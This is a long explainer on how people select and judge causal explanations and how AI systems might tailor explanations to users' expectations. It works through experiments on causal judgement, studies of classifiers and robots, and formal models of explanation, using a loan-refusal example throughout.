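In one story from the first experiment, Billy and Suzy arrive at an office at the same time and set off a motion detector. In some versions the detector needs two people to go off, and in others it needs only one. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is either supposed to be there or has been told to stay away. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. Other stories included a bridge collapse and two people starting a car. The second experiment used likely and unlikely events instead of permitted and forbidden acts. The table gives the average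 ratings.

| Cause that participants rated | Outcome needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Permitted act | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

All four differences between the abnormal and the normal version were statistically significant. Icard and colleagues analysed 426 answers in the first experiment and 370 in the second, where they excluded 110 of the 480 people for failing simple questions about the story. The results therefore describe fairly attentive readers.

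To explain the reversal, Icard and colleagues suppose that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and mostly normal ones. If a cause is rare, people mostly imagine the situation without it and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. This tests whether the cause was necessary. If the cause is common, they mostly imagine it present and ask whether it would have been enough while other things varied. The strength of a cause C is then

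strength = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

where P(C) is how normal the cause is. If the outcome needs both C and another cause A, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A). If either is enough and both are present, the necessity of C is 0 and its sufficiency is 1.

Suppose that 10% of applicants have a missed payment and 60% have a low income. If the bank refused only people with both, the missed payment would have a strength of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the low income would have a strength of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If the bank refused anyone with either, the strengths would be 0.1 for the missed payment and 0.6 for the low income, so the low income would be the stronger cause.

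These experiments used only two causes at a time, while Ana's rule has three and combines the two structures. If the formula also applies to her rule, the missed payment is the strongest cause, followed by whichever of low income and high debt is more common among applicants. A bank with many low-income applicants and few heavily indebted ones would then choose the two causes in the letter and leave out her debt, the omission most likely to mislead her.

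### Effects on the other causes

An unusual cause can also change how people see the other causes of the same event. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with an 1870 court case in which a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid the gunpowder where they knew the child could find it, and the child was injured. The court decided that because the mother and aunt had been negligent, the seller was not the cause.

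Kominsky and colleagues found the same pattern in four experiments. In the first, with 60 people, Sue buys one of a pair of bookends and Bill gets the other from a friend, either by buying it or by stealing it. Agreement that Sue caused the two of them to have the pair was 4.40 on a scale of 1 to 7 when Bill bought his and 3.37 when he stole it, though Sue did the same thing in both versions.

Two later experiments compared the two causal structures. The first was an earlier use of the motion detector story. When the detector needed two people, Suzy's average rating fell from 4.11 to 2.46 if Billy wasn't supposed to be there. When one person was enough, it hardly changed (4.62 and 4.53). In the last experiment, a player won a game after flipping heads and rolling high enough with two dice. When winning required both, the coin's rating fell from 5.19 to 2.88 if the necessary roll was very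 unlikely. It didn't fall when either the coin or the dice could win the game.

Kominsky and colleagues attribute this to what people imagine. Bill's theft makes people imagine that he hadn't stolen the bookend, in which case Sue's purchase wouldn't have been enough to complete the pair. But Suzy can set off a one-person detector whatever Billy does.

These experiments collected ratings, but an explainer has to choose which causes to mention. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (2014) reports an experiment in which participants chose the cause. Two employees, Alice and Zoe, log in at the same time, and the result is neutral. When neither had broken a rule, 81.5% of participants chose both women as the cause, but 80.4% (74 of 92) chose Zoe alone when she had violated company policy.

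### Replications and a complication

*Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019) reports two experiments that varied the probability of each cause over a range of values. As in earlier work, participants favored unusual causes when the outcome needed both causes, and likely causes when either was enough. When either was enough, the probability of one cause also affected ratings of the other, in the opposite direction from when both were needed. Kominsky and colleagues had found no such effect, and the formula above doesn't allow for one.

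Konuk and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gerstenberg and Icard among the work that supports models of this kind. They also build on a 2023 study by Quillien and Lucas, in which the rarest cause did not rank highest.

In March 2026, Konuk and colleagues published a new version of that experiment, with 356 people in the analysis. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 5% in one urn, 50% in another and 95% in the third. Participants first played ten rounds. They then saw somebody draw three coloured balls and win, and rated how much each ball was the reason for the win.

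As in the 2023 study, the ball from the 50% urn got the highest rating. Ratings for the rarest and most common balls did not differ significantly. We can see why by calculating the player's chance of winning before any balls are drawn.

| Chance of a coloured ball | Chance of winning without it | Chance of winning with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 4.75% | 95.25% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 52.5% |

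The player almost always gets a coloured ball from the 95% urn and almost never from the 5% urn, so the outcome of the game usually depends on the 50% urn. Quillien and Lucas's model accounts for this by measuring how closely each cause correlates with the outcome across the situations people imagine.

When Konuk and colleagues asked about pairs of balls, people rated the 50% and 95% pair above the 5% and 50% pair, although they had rated the 5% and 95% balls about equally on their own. A bank therefore can't always find the best pair of causes for a letter by rating each cause separately and taking the top two. Quillien worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. Konuk and colleagues also did not preregister their study. Still, the main finding about single causes has now appeared twice, which is a good reason not to treat "cite the rarest cause" as a general rule.

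### Unusual events and forbidden acts

"Abnormal" can mean that something seldom happens or that it shouldn't happen. Researchers say the first violates a statistical norm and the second violates a prescriptive norm, such as a moral rule. The experiments above found the same pattern for both.

Acts that break a rule are usually also unusual, but psychologists have separated the two. In a story that Icard and colleagues retell, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and later she has none left to write down an important message. Professors and assistants both usually take pens, so neither act is unusual, but people are more inclined to say that the professor caused the problem if the rules forbid professors to take pens. In another study, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors always took them against the rules.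 Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause, so in this case the rule mattered more than how often each group took pens.

Some researchers think people call a rule-breaker the cause because they want to blame somebody. That would explain the pens, but it doesn't easily explain why people rate a forbidden act as less of a cause than a permitted one when either alone would have been enough. Kominsky and colleagues also found that one person's rule-breaking lowered the other person's causal rating when the result was good, as when the two accidentally deleted dangerous computer viruses. Blame may still play some part, because breaking a rule raised the rule-breaker's rating less in the story about starting a car, where the outcome was good, than in the other stories. Harding and colleagues instead derive the effects of norms from how people communicate.

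Moral judgments influence which causes people name. Icard and colleagues mention a study in which people with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia gave opposing answers, in line with those views, about what caused an outcome. Ana's missed payment and the bank's income threshold both contributed to her loan refusal, but a loan officer who regards the missed payment as a broken promise may name the payment, while a critic who thinks the threshold is unfair may name the threshold.

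### Should an AI system follow the same habits?

These experiments describe how people explain things, but an AI system shouldn't necessarily explain things the same way, because some of these habits are unreliable. Miller describes a study about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. People preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes. That may be sensible, but in a similar experiment Tania Lombrozo told people how common each disease was, and they still tended to choose a single cause when a combination was more likely, unless the combination was much more likely.

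People also tend to pick causes that come to mind easily. When asked why they find spiders scary, they are more likely to mention the legs than their parents' fear of spiders, even though people with a spider phobia more often have relatives who fear them. Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon suggest this is because we can see a spider's legs, while family history takes more effort to recall. A program built to imitate this habit might always cite the most striking entry in Ana's file and never the bank's decision about how late a payment must be to count as missed.

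Short explanations also have drawbacks. The bank's letter to Ana, for example, is accurate but incomplete. Miller describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues with a program that recommends songs. Participants understood the program best when its explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to use. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification.

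The main reply is that users will interpret an explanation according to these habits whether or not the explainer follows them. Suppose the bank told Ana, "We refused you because you applied for a loan." This is true in the same way as the statement about oxygen, because the bank could not have refused her if she hadn't applied. But she would expect the bank to mention something unusual about her case, and might conclude that it refuses everyone. The participants in the *Explanation Navigator* study who misread counterfactuals made a similar mistake.

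Miller adds that researchers who ignore the psychology of explanation tend to rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge which explanations will help someone who has never seen it.

This reply shows that an explainer needs to know people's habits, but not that it should always follow them. If the bank knows that Ana will probably read the causes in its letter as the ones she has to change, it can add that her debt would have led to the same decision even if her income had been higher. A person explaining the refusal in the ordinary way might well leave this out.

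## How the user's expectations change what should be explained

What the bank should put in its letter also depends on what Ana believed before she opened it. Imagine three versions of her with the same file and the same refusal but different beliefs.

In one version, Ana doesn't know that her record contains a missed payment, perhaps because the last bill for an old phone contract went to a previous address. She needs to be told this cause, and can then probably guess most of the rest, since most people know that lenders dislike missed payments.

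In another case, she knows about the missed payment but thinks it is harmless because she paid a week later. She learns nothing new from a letter that mentions only the missed payment. She needs to know the model's rule, which is to refuse anyone with a missed payment who also has a low income or high debt.

Or she may have expected the refusal all along, in which case she may not need an explanation.

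Ana's own expectation matters here, and it is different from how abnormal a cause is. A missed payment can be very rare among the bank's applicants and still be something Ana already knew about.

### Surprising labels from a text classifier

The most direct evidence comes from two studies of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Riveiro (2024) summarises both in the slides for a talk, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*.

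In the first study, from 2021, Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill compared factual and counterfactual explanations. A factual explanation cites the features of the text that led to the label. A counterfactual explanation includes the foil, the label the user expected. Suppose a classifier labels a report on a football match "politics" because the report contains the word "minister". The factual explanation would cite that word, and the counterfactual explanation would add that without it the label would have been "sport".

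They expected factual explanations to suit correct labels, because those are the labels people expect, and counterfactual explanations to suit incorrect ones. They measured how well people understood the system and performed, how satisfying and complete they found the explanation, and whether they felt a need for further interaction. The results supported the hypothesis about factual explanations but not the one about counterfactuals.

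This result is hard to reconcile with the view that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?". If that view were complete, people should want an explanation that names the Q they had in mind. One possible reason for the result is that a counterfactual shows how to get the other label but not why the classifier works so strangely. Someone who learns that the word "minister" decided the label may still wonder why it outweighed twenty words about football.

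Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, then asked people directly which explanation they would prefer. They described scenarios in which the classifier's output did or didn't match what a user would expect. One group answered multiple-choice questions and the other wrote free-text answers. According to the slides, the free-text group had 55 participants. The multiple-choice group probably had 162, but the slides don't label that number.

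When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and those who did want one preferred a factual explanation. When the output didn't match, people agreed less in their multiple-choice answers. In their free-text answers, they slightly favoured mechanistic explanations, which describe how the system's internal workings led to the output.

The difference between the two groups may be partly due to the questionnaire. The slides list five choices: factual, counterfactual, hybrid, other information and no explanation. If those were the only options, anyone who wanted a mechanistic explanation would have had to pick "other information" or settle for one of the others. Riveiro and Thill conclude that the results are sensitive to the exact set-up, and suggest this may explain some of the disagreement in the wider literature.

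People may prefer mechanistic explanations because they want to correct their picture of the system before they think about alternatives. Riveiro raises this possibility and suggests that counterfactuals may become useful once people know the basics of how a system works. For example, if Ana thinks a missed payment is harmless and the bank tells her only that it would have approved her without the missed payment, she will know that her picture of the model is wrong, but not what to replace it with.

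The results of both studies may also apply less to Ana, because the participants judged somebody else's classifier and had nothing to lose from a wrong label. People who are content with no explanation for a correctly labelled text may still want one when their own loan is refused, even if they expected the refusal.

### The XPECT project

Riveiro now leads XPECT, a project funded by the Swedish Research Council. Its web page at Jönköping University, *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, lists two questions: how to model people's expectations, and how to use the model to tailor explanations. The researchers plan to test their answers in the laboratory and in case studies with clinicians and teachers.

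According to the page, earlier studies demonstrated that when an AI system does something unexpected, people want an explanation that addresses what they expected, "not only information about the AI system's internal mechanisms". That claim is stronger than the text classifier results support. Explanations that contained the expected label didn't have the predicted effect, and the free-text answers leaned, if anything, towards internal mechanisms. A more cautious claim would be that people want different things when a system surprises them, and that naming the foil isn't enough.

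The later results bear on this only indirectly, because they concern how an explanation is delivered rather than its content. Riveiro's slides from a 2025 talk, *Explainable AI*, describe a study with Neziha Akalin of robots that decline a user's request. A refusal clearly violates the user's expectation, because the user has just told the robot what to do. Participants strongly preferred spoken explanations, with lights, sounds or gestures added in urgent situations, and they wanted to be able to ask follow-up questions.

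The same slides summarise a review of 95 empirical studies of explanations from AI systems, which found few realistic experiments and no shared theory. They also list a study, done with Eveline Ingesson, of when people want explanations, but give no results.

### Lay users facing a prediction they didn't expect

Interviews can show why people's preferences vary so much. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training about four imagined AI systems, one each for predicting house prices, estimating diabetes risk, driving a car and identifying birds. Participants saw cards with twelve forms of explanation, such as feature attributions, similar examples and decision trees. They chose and ranked the cards they would want for different purposes, such as dealing with an unexpected prediction.

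The participants' choices depended on what they wanted to do about the surprise. One participant, given an unexpected house price, wanted to see similar houses to reconsider their own estimate. Another wanted to see similar birds to judge the system. They thought that if their own answer was among the examples, the system might only need some improvement, but otherwise it might be completely unreliable. When the system named an unexpected bird, the participant who had asked for similar houses wanted precise written text, to see whether it could prove them wrong.

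This suggests that surprise creates at least two needs. Some people suspect that they are wrong and want evidence about the world, while others suspect the system and want evidence about how it works. A questionnaire that records only which type of explanation people prefer will mix the two groups, which may be another reason the answers about the text classifier were scattered.

People sometimes wanted an explanation even when the result matched their expectations. One participant, discussing a house price they had expected, still wanted a table comparing their house with others. However, someone who is being interviewed about explanations and has twelve cards in front of them is likely to choose something, and might never open such a table at home.

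Counterfactuals again had a mixed reception. Participants liked using them to find ways to raise a house price, but some confused them with feature attributions, and one feared that seeing two similar birds side by side would make them remember the wrong thing. Jin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 1,150 people on an online drawing and guessing platform. Counterfactual examples there didn't always improve people's opinion of the system, because the examples exposed its limitations and could be confusing or unexpected.

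### A robot that goes to the dishwasher first

Suppose you ask a household robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens the door. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) used six scenarios like this in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* to find out when people want an explanation and what it should contain.

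Thirty-three students, doctoral researchers and faculty members took an online survey. Each read at least three scenarios in which a robot did something likely to be unexpected. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six explanations were from 1 to 5.

The 120 answers showed a clear link between surprise and wanting an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. Wang and colleagues describe this as making people more than three times as likely to want an explanation, but odds are not the same as probabilities. In their statistical model, the odds are

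odds = 0.22 × 3.30^surprise

If surprise entered the model on the scale that participants used, the probability of wanting an explanation is about 42% at a rating of 1 (not surprised at all), 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3. The 42% figure is rough, because the sample was small and the scenarios weren't designed to be unsurprising, but it is some evidence against treating surprise as the only reason to explain.

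The survey found larger differences in what people wanted to hear:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

In the cups example, the key fact is that the dishwasher door is closed. The overall goal, putting the cups away, explains very little because the user set it. A letter saying that the bank wants to lend responsibly would likewise explain very little to Ana.

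Wang and colleagues turned the findings into two algorithms for robots that store their beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. One determines when the robot explains an action. For each action, the robot keeps a set of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets therefore explains an action only the first time it follows a particular other action. The programmer can fill in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, and keep separate sets for different users.

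The other algorithm decides what to say. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan, including those attached to any larger plans that contain the current one. It then looks ahead for the next action that changes one of those conditions. In this case, the robot would report that the door is closed and that it is going to open the door. Both algorithms ran successfully on a simulated household robot, but the test involved no users, so we don't know whether the algorithms reliably identify what surprises people.

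### What the user doesn't share

The robot's sets of expected actions can be used to guess that a user is surprised, but not why. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) address the cause of the surprise in *Finding Uncommon Ground*. They assume that the AI system reasons from explicit facts and rules, so if the user expected a different result, the reasoning must include a fact or rule that the user doesn't know or accept. They call this the uncommon ground and argue that a good explanation should present it.

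In their example, a robot has helped its owner bake a birthday cake and put it outside on the patio. The owner asks why. The literal answer is that the cake has to stay cool, but the owner knows that and expected to find it somewhere else. They may not have realised that the cake is too big for the fridge, or they may have known this but thought the hallway was just as cool as the patio. They may also know all of this and still think that a patio is no place for a cake, in which case they will want to correct the robot.

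The usual ways of choosing an explanation don't distinguish between these owners. A program could report the fact that most influenced the decision, the last step in the reasoning or the most specific rule, but an explanation that is right for one owner would be useless to another. Spillner and colleagues instead have the robot record how much evidence it has that the user shares each belief. In their illustration, a fact gets three stars if the user told the robot about it, two if the robot knows the user has perceived it, and one if it is a common fact that the user has agreed with before. Rules get stars in a similar way. When the user asks for an explanation, the robot presents the fact or rule with the fewest stars. If the owner hasn't been outside, that is the temperature on the patio.

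We can apply the same method to the bank. Ana entered her income and debts on the application form, so those facts would get three stars. The missed payment came from a credit agency, and nothing shows that she knows about it, so the bank would mention it. If she had written on the form that she once paid a bill late, the missed payment would have support but the rule would not, and the bank would explain the rule. (Peter Gärdenfors's measure of surprise and a planning technique called model reconciliation express related ideas formally.)

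The method has gaps, some of which Spillner and colleagues acknowledge. Several facts or rules may have no support, and people change their minds. A more basic problem for the bank is that Ana can know a fact without knowing that it matters. Her income has three stars because she reported it herself, so the bank would leave it out of the explanation, even though she may not know that the bank considers it low. The model is also a proposal that nobody has tested with users. It would be hard to apply directly to a neural network, which has no list of facts and rules to put stars beside.

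### Finding out what a user expects

The simplest way to learn what users expect is to ask them. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking what other outcome the user had in mind, and Jin and colleagues suggest letting users choose the alternative prediction in a counterfactual. The bank could ask on its application form what decision Ana expects and why. Asking before the decision is better, because after a refusal she may misremember how confident she was. But answering takes effort from every applicant, including the many who would never have wanted an explanation.

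A system can also infer expectations from past behaviour, as both robot proposals do. This works best when the same person uses the same system every day. A household robot could learn within weeks that its owner knows where the plates go, while a bank may deal with Ana once in ten years. The bank could use other applicants' questions to guess what surprises people in her situation, but then it would be answering a typical applicant. It could not tell the three versions of Ana apart, because their files are identical. Riveiro lists a project that uses a card game to predict what people expect from robots. A card game is convenient because it has few possible moves and players reveal their expectations as they play.

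Eye-tracking might reveal what a user expected without the user having to state it. Riveiro lists a study that uses it to predict the foil in counterfactual explanations, but reports no results. This is plausible when the alternatives are visible. If someone sees the label "politics" and keeps looking back at "sport" in the list of categories, they may have expected "sport". It is less plausible for Ana's letter. If she keeps looking back at the line about her missed payment, she may not have known about it, or she may have known and be angry that the bank brought it up.

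All these methods focus on the output the user expects, but that isn't always enough. Two people can expect the same refusal for different reasons, and only one of them may have the right reason.

### When inaccurate outputs surprise people

Surprise might also protect users from a system's mistakes. If an output looks wrong, people may check it and rely on it less. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 218 people in 2022 and published the results in 2026 in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*.

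Participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm gave each applicant a suitability score from 0 to 100%, and participants then gave their own. For three applicants the algorithm's score was accurate, meaning it matched the judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three it was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

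| Average | Accurate scores | Inaccurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the participant's score and the algorithm's, in points | 14.65 | 26.94 |

Participants found the inaccurate scores less expected and moved their own scores further from them. In the statistical analysis, violated expectations accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, but for only 5.32 of the 12.29 points by which the distance between participants' scores and the algorithm's increased. Hunsicker and colleagues think that anchoring, where people's own scores stay close to whatever number they have just seen, may explain why expectations didn't account for the whole increase.

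The analysis can't establish that violated expectations caused the loss of trust. Participants reported how expected the algorithm's score was after giving their own score, and someone who had just written 60 would naturally call the algorithm's 20 unexpected. The researchers also changed this part of their plan while writing the paper. But the basic comparison between accurate and inaccurate scores is an experiment, and it shows that people can detect some large errors.

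Participants who saw the bar charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't (p = 0.003), even though Hunsicker and colleagues had designed the charts to expose the errors. In one chart, a long negative bar stood beside the applicant's final grade, but the CV showed that the grade was above average, which should have made participants suspicious. The charts made no significant difference for accurate scores. Participants with charts also felt that they understood the algorithm better, with an average of 3.04 out of 5 against 2.58 for those without.

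The finding about the charts came from an exploratory analysis, and the study used only one type of explanation and errors in only one direction. But the finding agrees with several earlier studies that Hunsicker and colleagues cite, in which explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice.

### Wrong answers that users expect

The text classifier and robot studies seem to support explaining only surprising outputs. This would save users time, and Riveiro notes that unnecessary explanations add to their mental effort. But users would get no warning when the system gives a wrong answer that they expected.

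| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user expected it | An explanation adds little | Nothing prompts the user to check |
| The user didn't expect it | An explanation can correct the user | An explanation might help the user find the error |

Suppose the missed payment on Ana's record belongs to another customer with the same name. Ana has never missed a payment, but she expects the bank to refuse her because she has a low income and high debt. It does refuse her, and because she isn't surprised, the bank doesn't explain. Without the other customer's missed payment, the model would have approved her despite her income and debt. Ana predicted the refusal but was mistaken about its cause, so she never learns that her record is wrong, and she may spend years reducing a debt that wasn't keeping her from a loan.

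None of these experiments appears to have tested this situation deliberately. The hypotheses in the 2021 text-classifier study treat correct outputs as expected and incorrect outputs as unexpected, which leaves out correct outputs that users don't expect and incorrect outputs that they do. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may be right when it contradicts a user, but they studied only errors that users might notice.

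Still, the results give some reason to worry. The inaccurate scores were far too low and participants had the CVs in front of them, yet they rated the unexpectedness of these scores at only 3.36 on average, not far above the middle of the scale. Smaller errors would presumably surprise people even less. If the algorithm had explained its scores only when participants showed clear signs of surprise, many of its mistakes would probably have gone unexplained.

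Learning from past behaviour can make this worse. The robot that explains each new sequence of actions once will then stop explaining it, even if the sequence is a mistake, because it counts any action it has explained as expected. In the model with stars, a rule gains support when the robot uses it and the user doesn't object. If an owner hasn't noticed that the robot stores medicine in a warm cupboard, the robot would become more confident that they approve, and less likely to mention it.

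Explaining everything may not solve this, given what happened with the bar charts. People may also read an explanation less critically when they expected the output. Jin and colleagues list confirmation bias as a drawback of feature attributions, and their participants tended to compare the attributions with their own judgement. Ana might see a large number beside "high debt", take it as confirming what she thought, and not look at the rest.

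It would be better if the choice to explain did not depend only on a guess about what surprises the user. The system could also explain a decision when its confidence is low or when it relies on a record that nobody has checked. For decisions with serious consequences, it could always give the main facts it used. Spillner and colleagues accept something like this for medicine and law, where explanations may have to be complete or the same for every user. The bank could then use Ana's expectations to decide what to add, such as the rule for someone who thinks a missed payment is harmless.

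For Ana, one extra line would probably be enough: "Our records show that you missed a payment in March." The participants who judged job applicants had to compare a bar chart with a stranger's CV to find the error, and most of them had little reason to make the effort. Ana knows whether she paid her bills, so she would probably catch a false statement about her record even in a letter she expected. This is a guess, but an experiment with errors of this kind could test it.

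## Formal models of an explainer who allows for what the user believes

Ana needs one letter if she doesn't know about her missed payment and another if she knows but thinks it is harmless, even though her file is the same in both cases. Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal models in which the user's beliefs help determine what counts as an explanation, or how good it is.

### Making the phenomenon less surprising

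Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that whether some sentences explain another depends partly on what the person asking already believes. Hempel and Oppenheim had supposed that it depends only on the sentences. On Gärdenfors's account, an explanation is information that would have made the phenomenon less surprising to the person asking.

When Ana asks why the model refused her, she is already certain that it did, and nothing she learns can make her more certain. Gärdenfors therefore considers a state of belief as close as possible to her present one, except that she doesn't yet know about the refusal. Using the probabilities in that state, the explanatory power of a statement is

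power = P(phenomenon | statement) − P(phenomenon)

The statement is an explanation if its power is positive and Ana doesn't already know whether it is true. Suppose she would have put the chance of a refusal at 20%, or at 90% if she had known about the missed payment. The missed payment then has a power of 0.7.

Gärdenfors also allows an explanation to include general statements along with particular facts. In one of his examples, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. A person asking why he has cancer needs to hear whichever part they don't know, his job or how asbestos is connected with cancer. The two versions of Ana also differ in whether they lack the particular fact or the general statement.

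In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013, first published in 1997), Chajewska and Halpern argue for dividing the two probabilities instead of subtracting them. Rises from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the ratios are 10 and 1.1. The choice doesn't affect which of two explanations of the same refusal has more power for Ana, because P(phenomenon) is the same for both.

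Neither formula requires an explanation to be a cause. Suppose the bank phones the applicants it approves and writes to those it refuses. If Ana had heard that a letter was coming, she would have been almost certain of a refusal, so the letter has a power of nearly 0.8. That is more than the missed payment has, even though the letter didn't cause the refusal. Halpern and Pearl make the same objection in *Causes and Explanations*, using the example of a falling barometer that "explains" the rain. They also repeat a more technical objection from Chajewska and Halpern. "The model refused Ana and it was raining at head office" makes the refusal certain, so it has the highest possible power, as long as Ana doesn't know about the weather.

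*An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs* (Gärdenfors, 1990) analyses causal beliefs in terms of similar changes to a state of belief. One option it describes is to keep all beliefs about what happened before the supposed cause. This might deal with the barometer example, because if we already believe that the air pressure fell, learning about the barometer doesn't make rain more likely. But somebody still has to decide which beliefs to keep and which to give up, and Gärdenfors says both his analyses reduce to this problem.

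### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

Halpern and Pearl also define an explanation relative to what the user believes, but they require it to cite an actual cause. They represent the user's beliefs as a set of situations that the user considers possible. A fact explains a phenomenon for that user if it meets four conditions:

- Known phenomenon: the phenomenon occurs in every situation the user considers possible.
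- Cause whenever true: in every possible situation where the fact is true, it is a cause of the phenomenon.
- Minimality: no part of the fact would meet the previous condition without the rest.
- New information: the user considers it possible that the fact is true and possible that it is false.

Suppose Ana's brother knows the bank's rule and hears that the model refused her, but knows nothing about her finances. He can work out that she has a missed payment, because the model refuses nobody without one. He can also work out that she has a low income, high debt or both, but not which. Her low income and her high debt are therefore each an explanation for him. The missed payment isn't, because he already knows about it, even though it is the only cause whose absence alone would have got her the loan.

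Some events have no explanation under this definition. If the brother also knew that Ana earned a good salary, only one situation would be possible, so nothing could be new to him. Halpern and Pearl accept this result because he would already know why the model refused her.

An event can also lack an explanation because the user's causal model has no variable for one of the event's causes. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a television that sometimes loses its picture for no known reason. Adding a variable for the unknown factor creates an explanation. They note that people have used gods in this way, and that doctors have used names for clusters of symptoms. A bank that told Ana "your internal score was too low" would be doing something similar if she had no idea what went into the score.

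The second condition is strict enough to exclude some explanations that most people would accept. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan, and we learn that she went on holiday to the Canary Islands. She might have had bad weather there and got the tan at a salon, so the holiday isn't a cause in every situation where she took it. Halpern and Pearl therefore call it a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that the holiday caused the tan, given that she went.

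Halpern and Pearl also revise Gärdenfors's measure of power so that it counts only situations in which the fact is a cause of the phenomenon. The barometer then has no power. Power and goodness can still conflict. If a user thinks there is a tiny chance that a forest fire burned without oxygen, oxygen is a very good partial explanation of the fire but has hardly any power. Halpern and Pearl say they have no tools for weighing goodness, power and the probability of the explanation against each other.

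Later versions changed the conditions. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses Halpern's 2016 definition, which adds an explicit requirement that the explanation be sufficient for the phenomenon. If a fire may have needed both lightning and a dropped match, only the two together explain it. Newer work also treats the last condition as optional. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) counts Suzy's and Billy's throws as an explanation of the broken bottle even for someone who already knew about both, but calls that explanation "trivial".

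### A speaker who thinks about the listener

Neither Gärdenfors nor Halpern and Pearl include an explainer in their definitions. Harding and colleagues add one, and call the explainer the speaker and the user the listener. In their version of the suntan story, Alice comes back from a work trip to Rome with a tan, and Bob asks her why.

Bob knows that Alice would have a tan if she had been in Rome while it was sunny there, or if she had been to a tanning salon. Five situations are compatible with her tan:

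| Alice was in Rome | It was sunny in Rome | Alice went to a salon | Being in Rome was a cause of the tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alice answers, "Because I was in Rome." In the model, a "because" statement is true only if it cites an actual cause, so Bob keeps the two situations in which being in Rome caused the tan. He can conclude that it was sunny, although Alice didn't mention the weather. If she had said only "I was in Rome", three situations would have remained, including one in which it rained.

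The full model has four steps.

1. A literal listener hears the message, rules out every situation in which it is false, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.
2. The speaker predicts what this listener would do after each possible message. She prefers the message that leads to the best result for him, less the cost of producing and understanding it. The probability that she chooses a message is proportional to exp(β × (usefulness − cost)), where β measures how reliably she picks the best one.
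3. A pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose this message over the others, and changes his beliefs accordingly.
4. The goodness of the explanation is how well this listener does after hearing it, minus how well he would have done without it.

Goodness can be negative, in which case the speaker should have kept quiet.

One of the paper's examples shows what the third step adds. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is a cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday and wonders whether that matters too. When Charlie leaves the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to mention only one cause and says, "Because you were late."

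A literal listener would learn nothing from this, because Bob already knew it. But if the birthday had contributed, Bob would have needed to apologise for it, so Alice would have mentioned it. Bob can therefore conclude that it didn't contribute. The paper scores the right apology as 1 and the wrong one as −1. If Bob thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, he would score 0 on average without Alice's answer and 1 with it, so the explanation has a goodness of 1.

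The same reasoning shows how the bank's letter can mislead Ana by leaving out her debt. If she assumes that the bank would have mentioned the debt had it mattered, she will conclude that it didn't. That is a sensible inference about a helpful explainer, but in this case the debt did matter.

### Useful causes

A cause can be informative without being useful. Suppose a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob's house also has a thatched roof, so he wants to know why the other one burned. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: fires like this depend only on the roof, they depend only on the drought, they need both, or either is enough. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if only the drought matters, and −1 otherwise.

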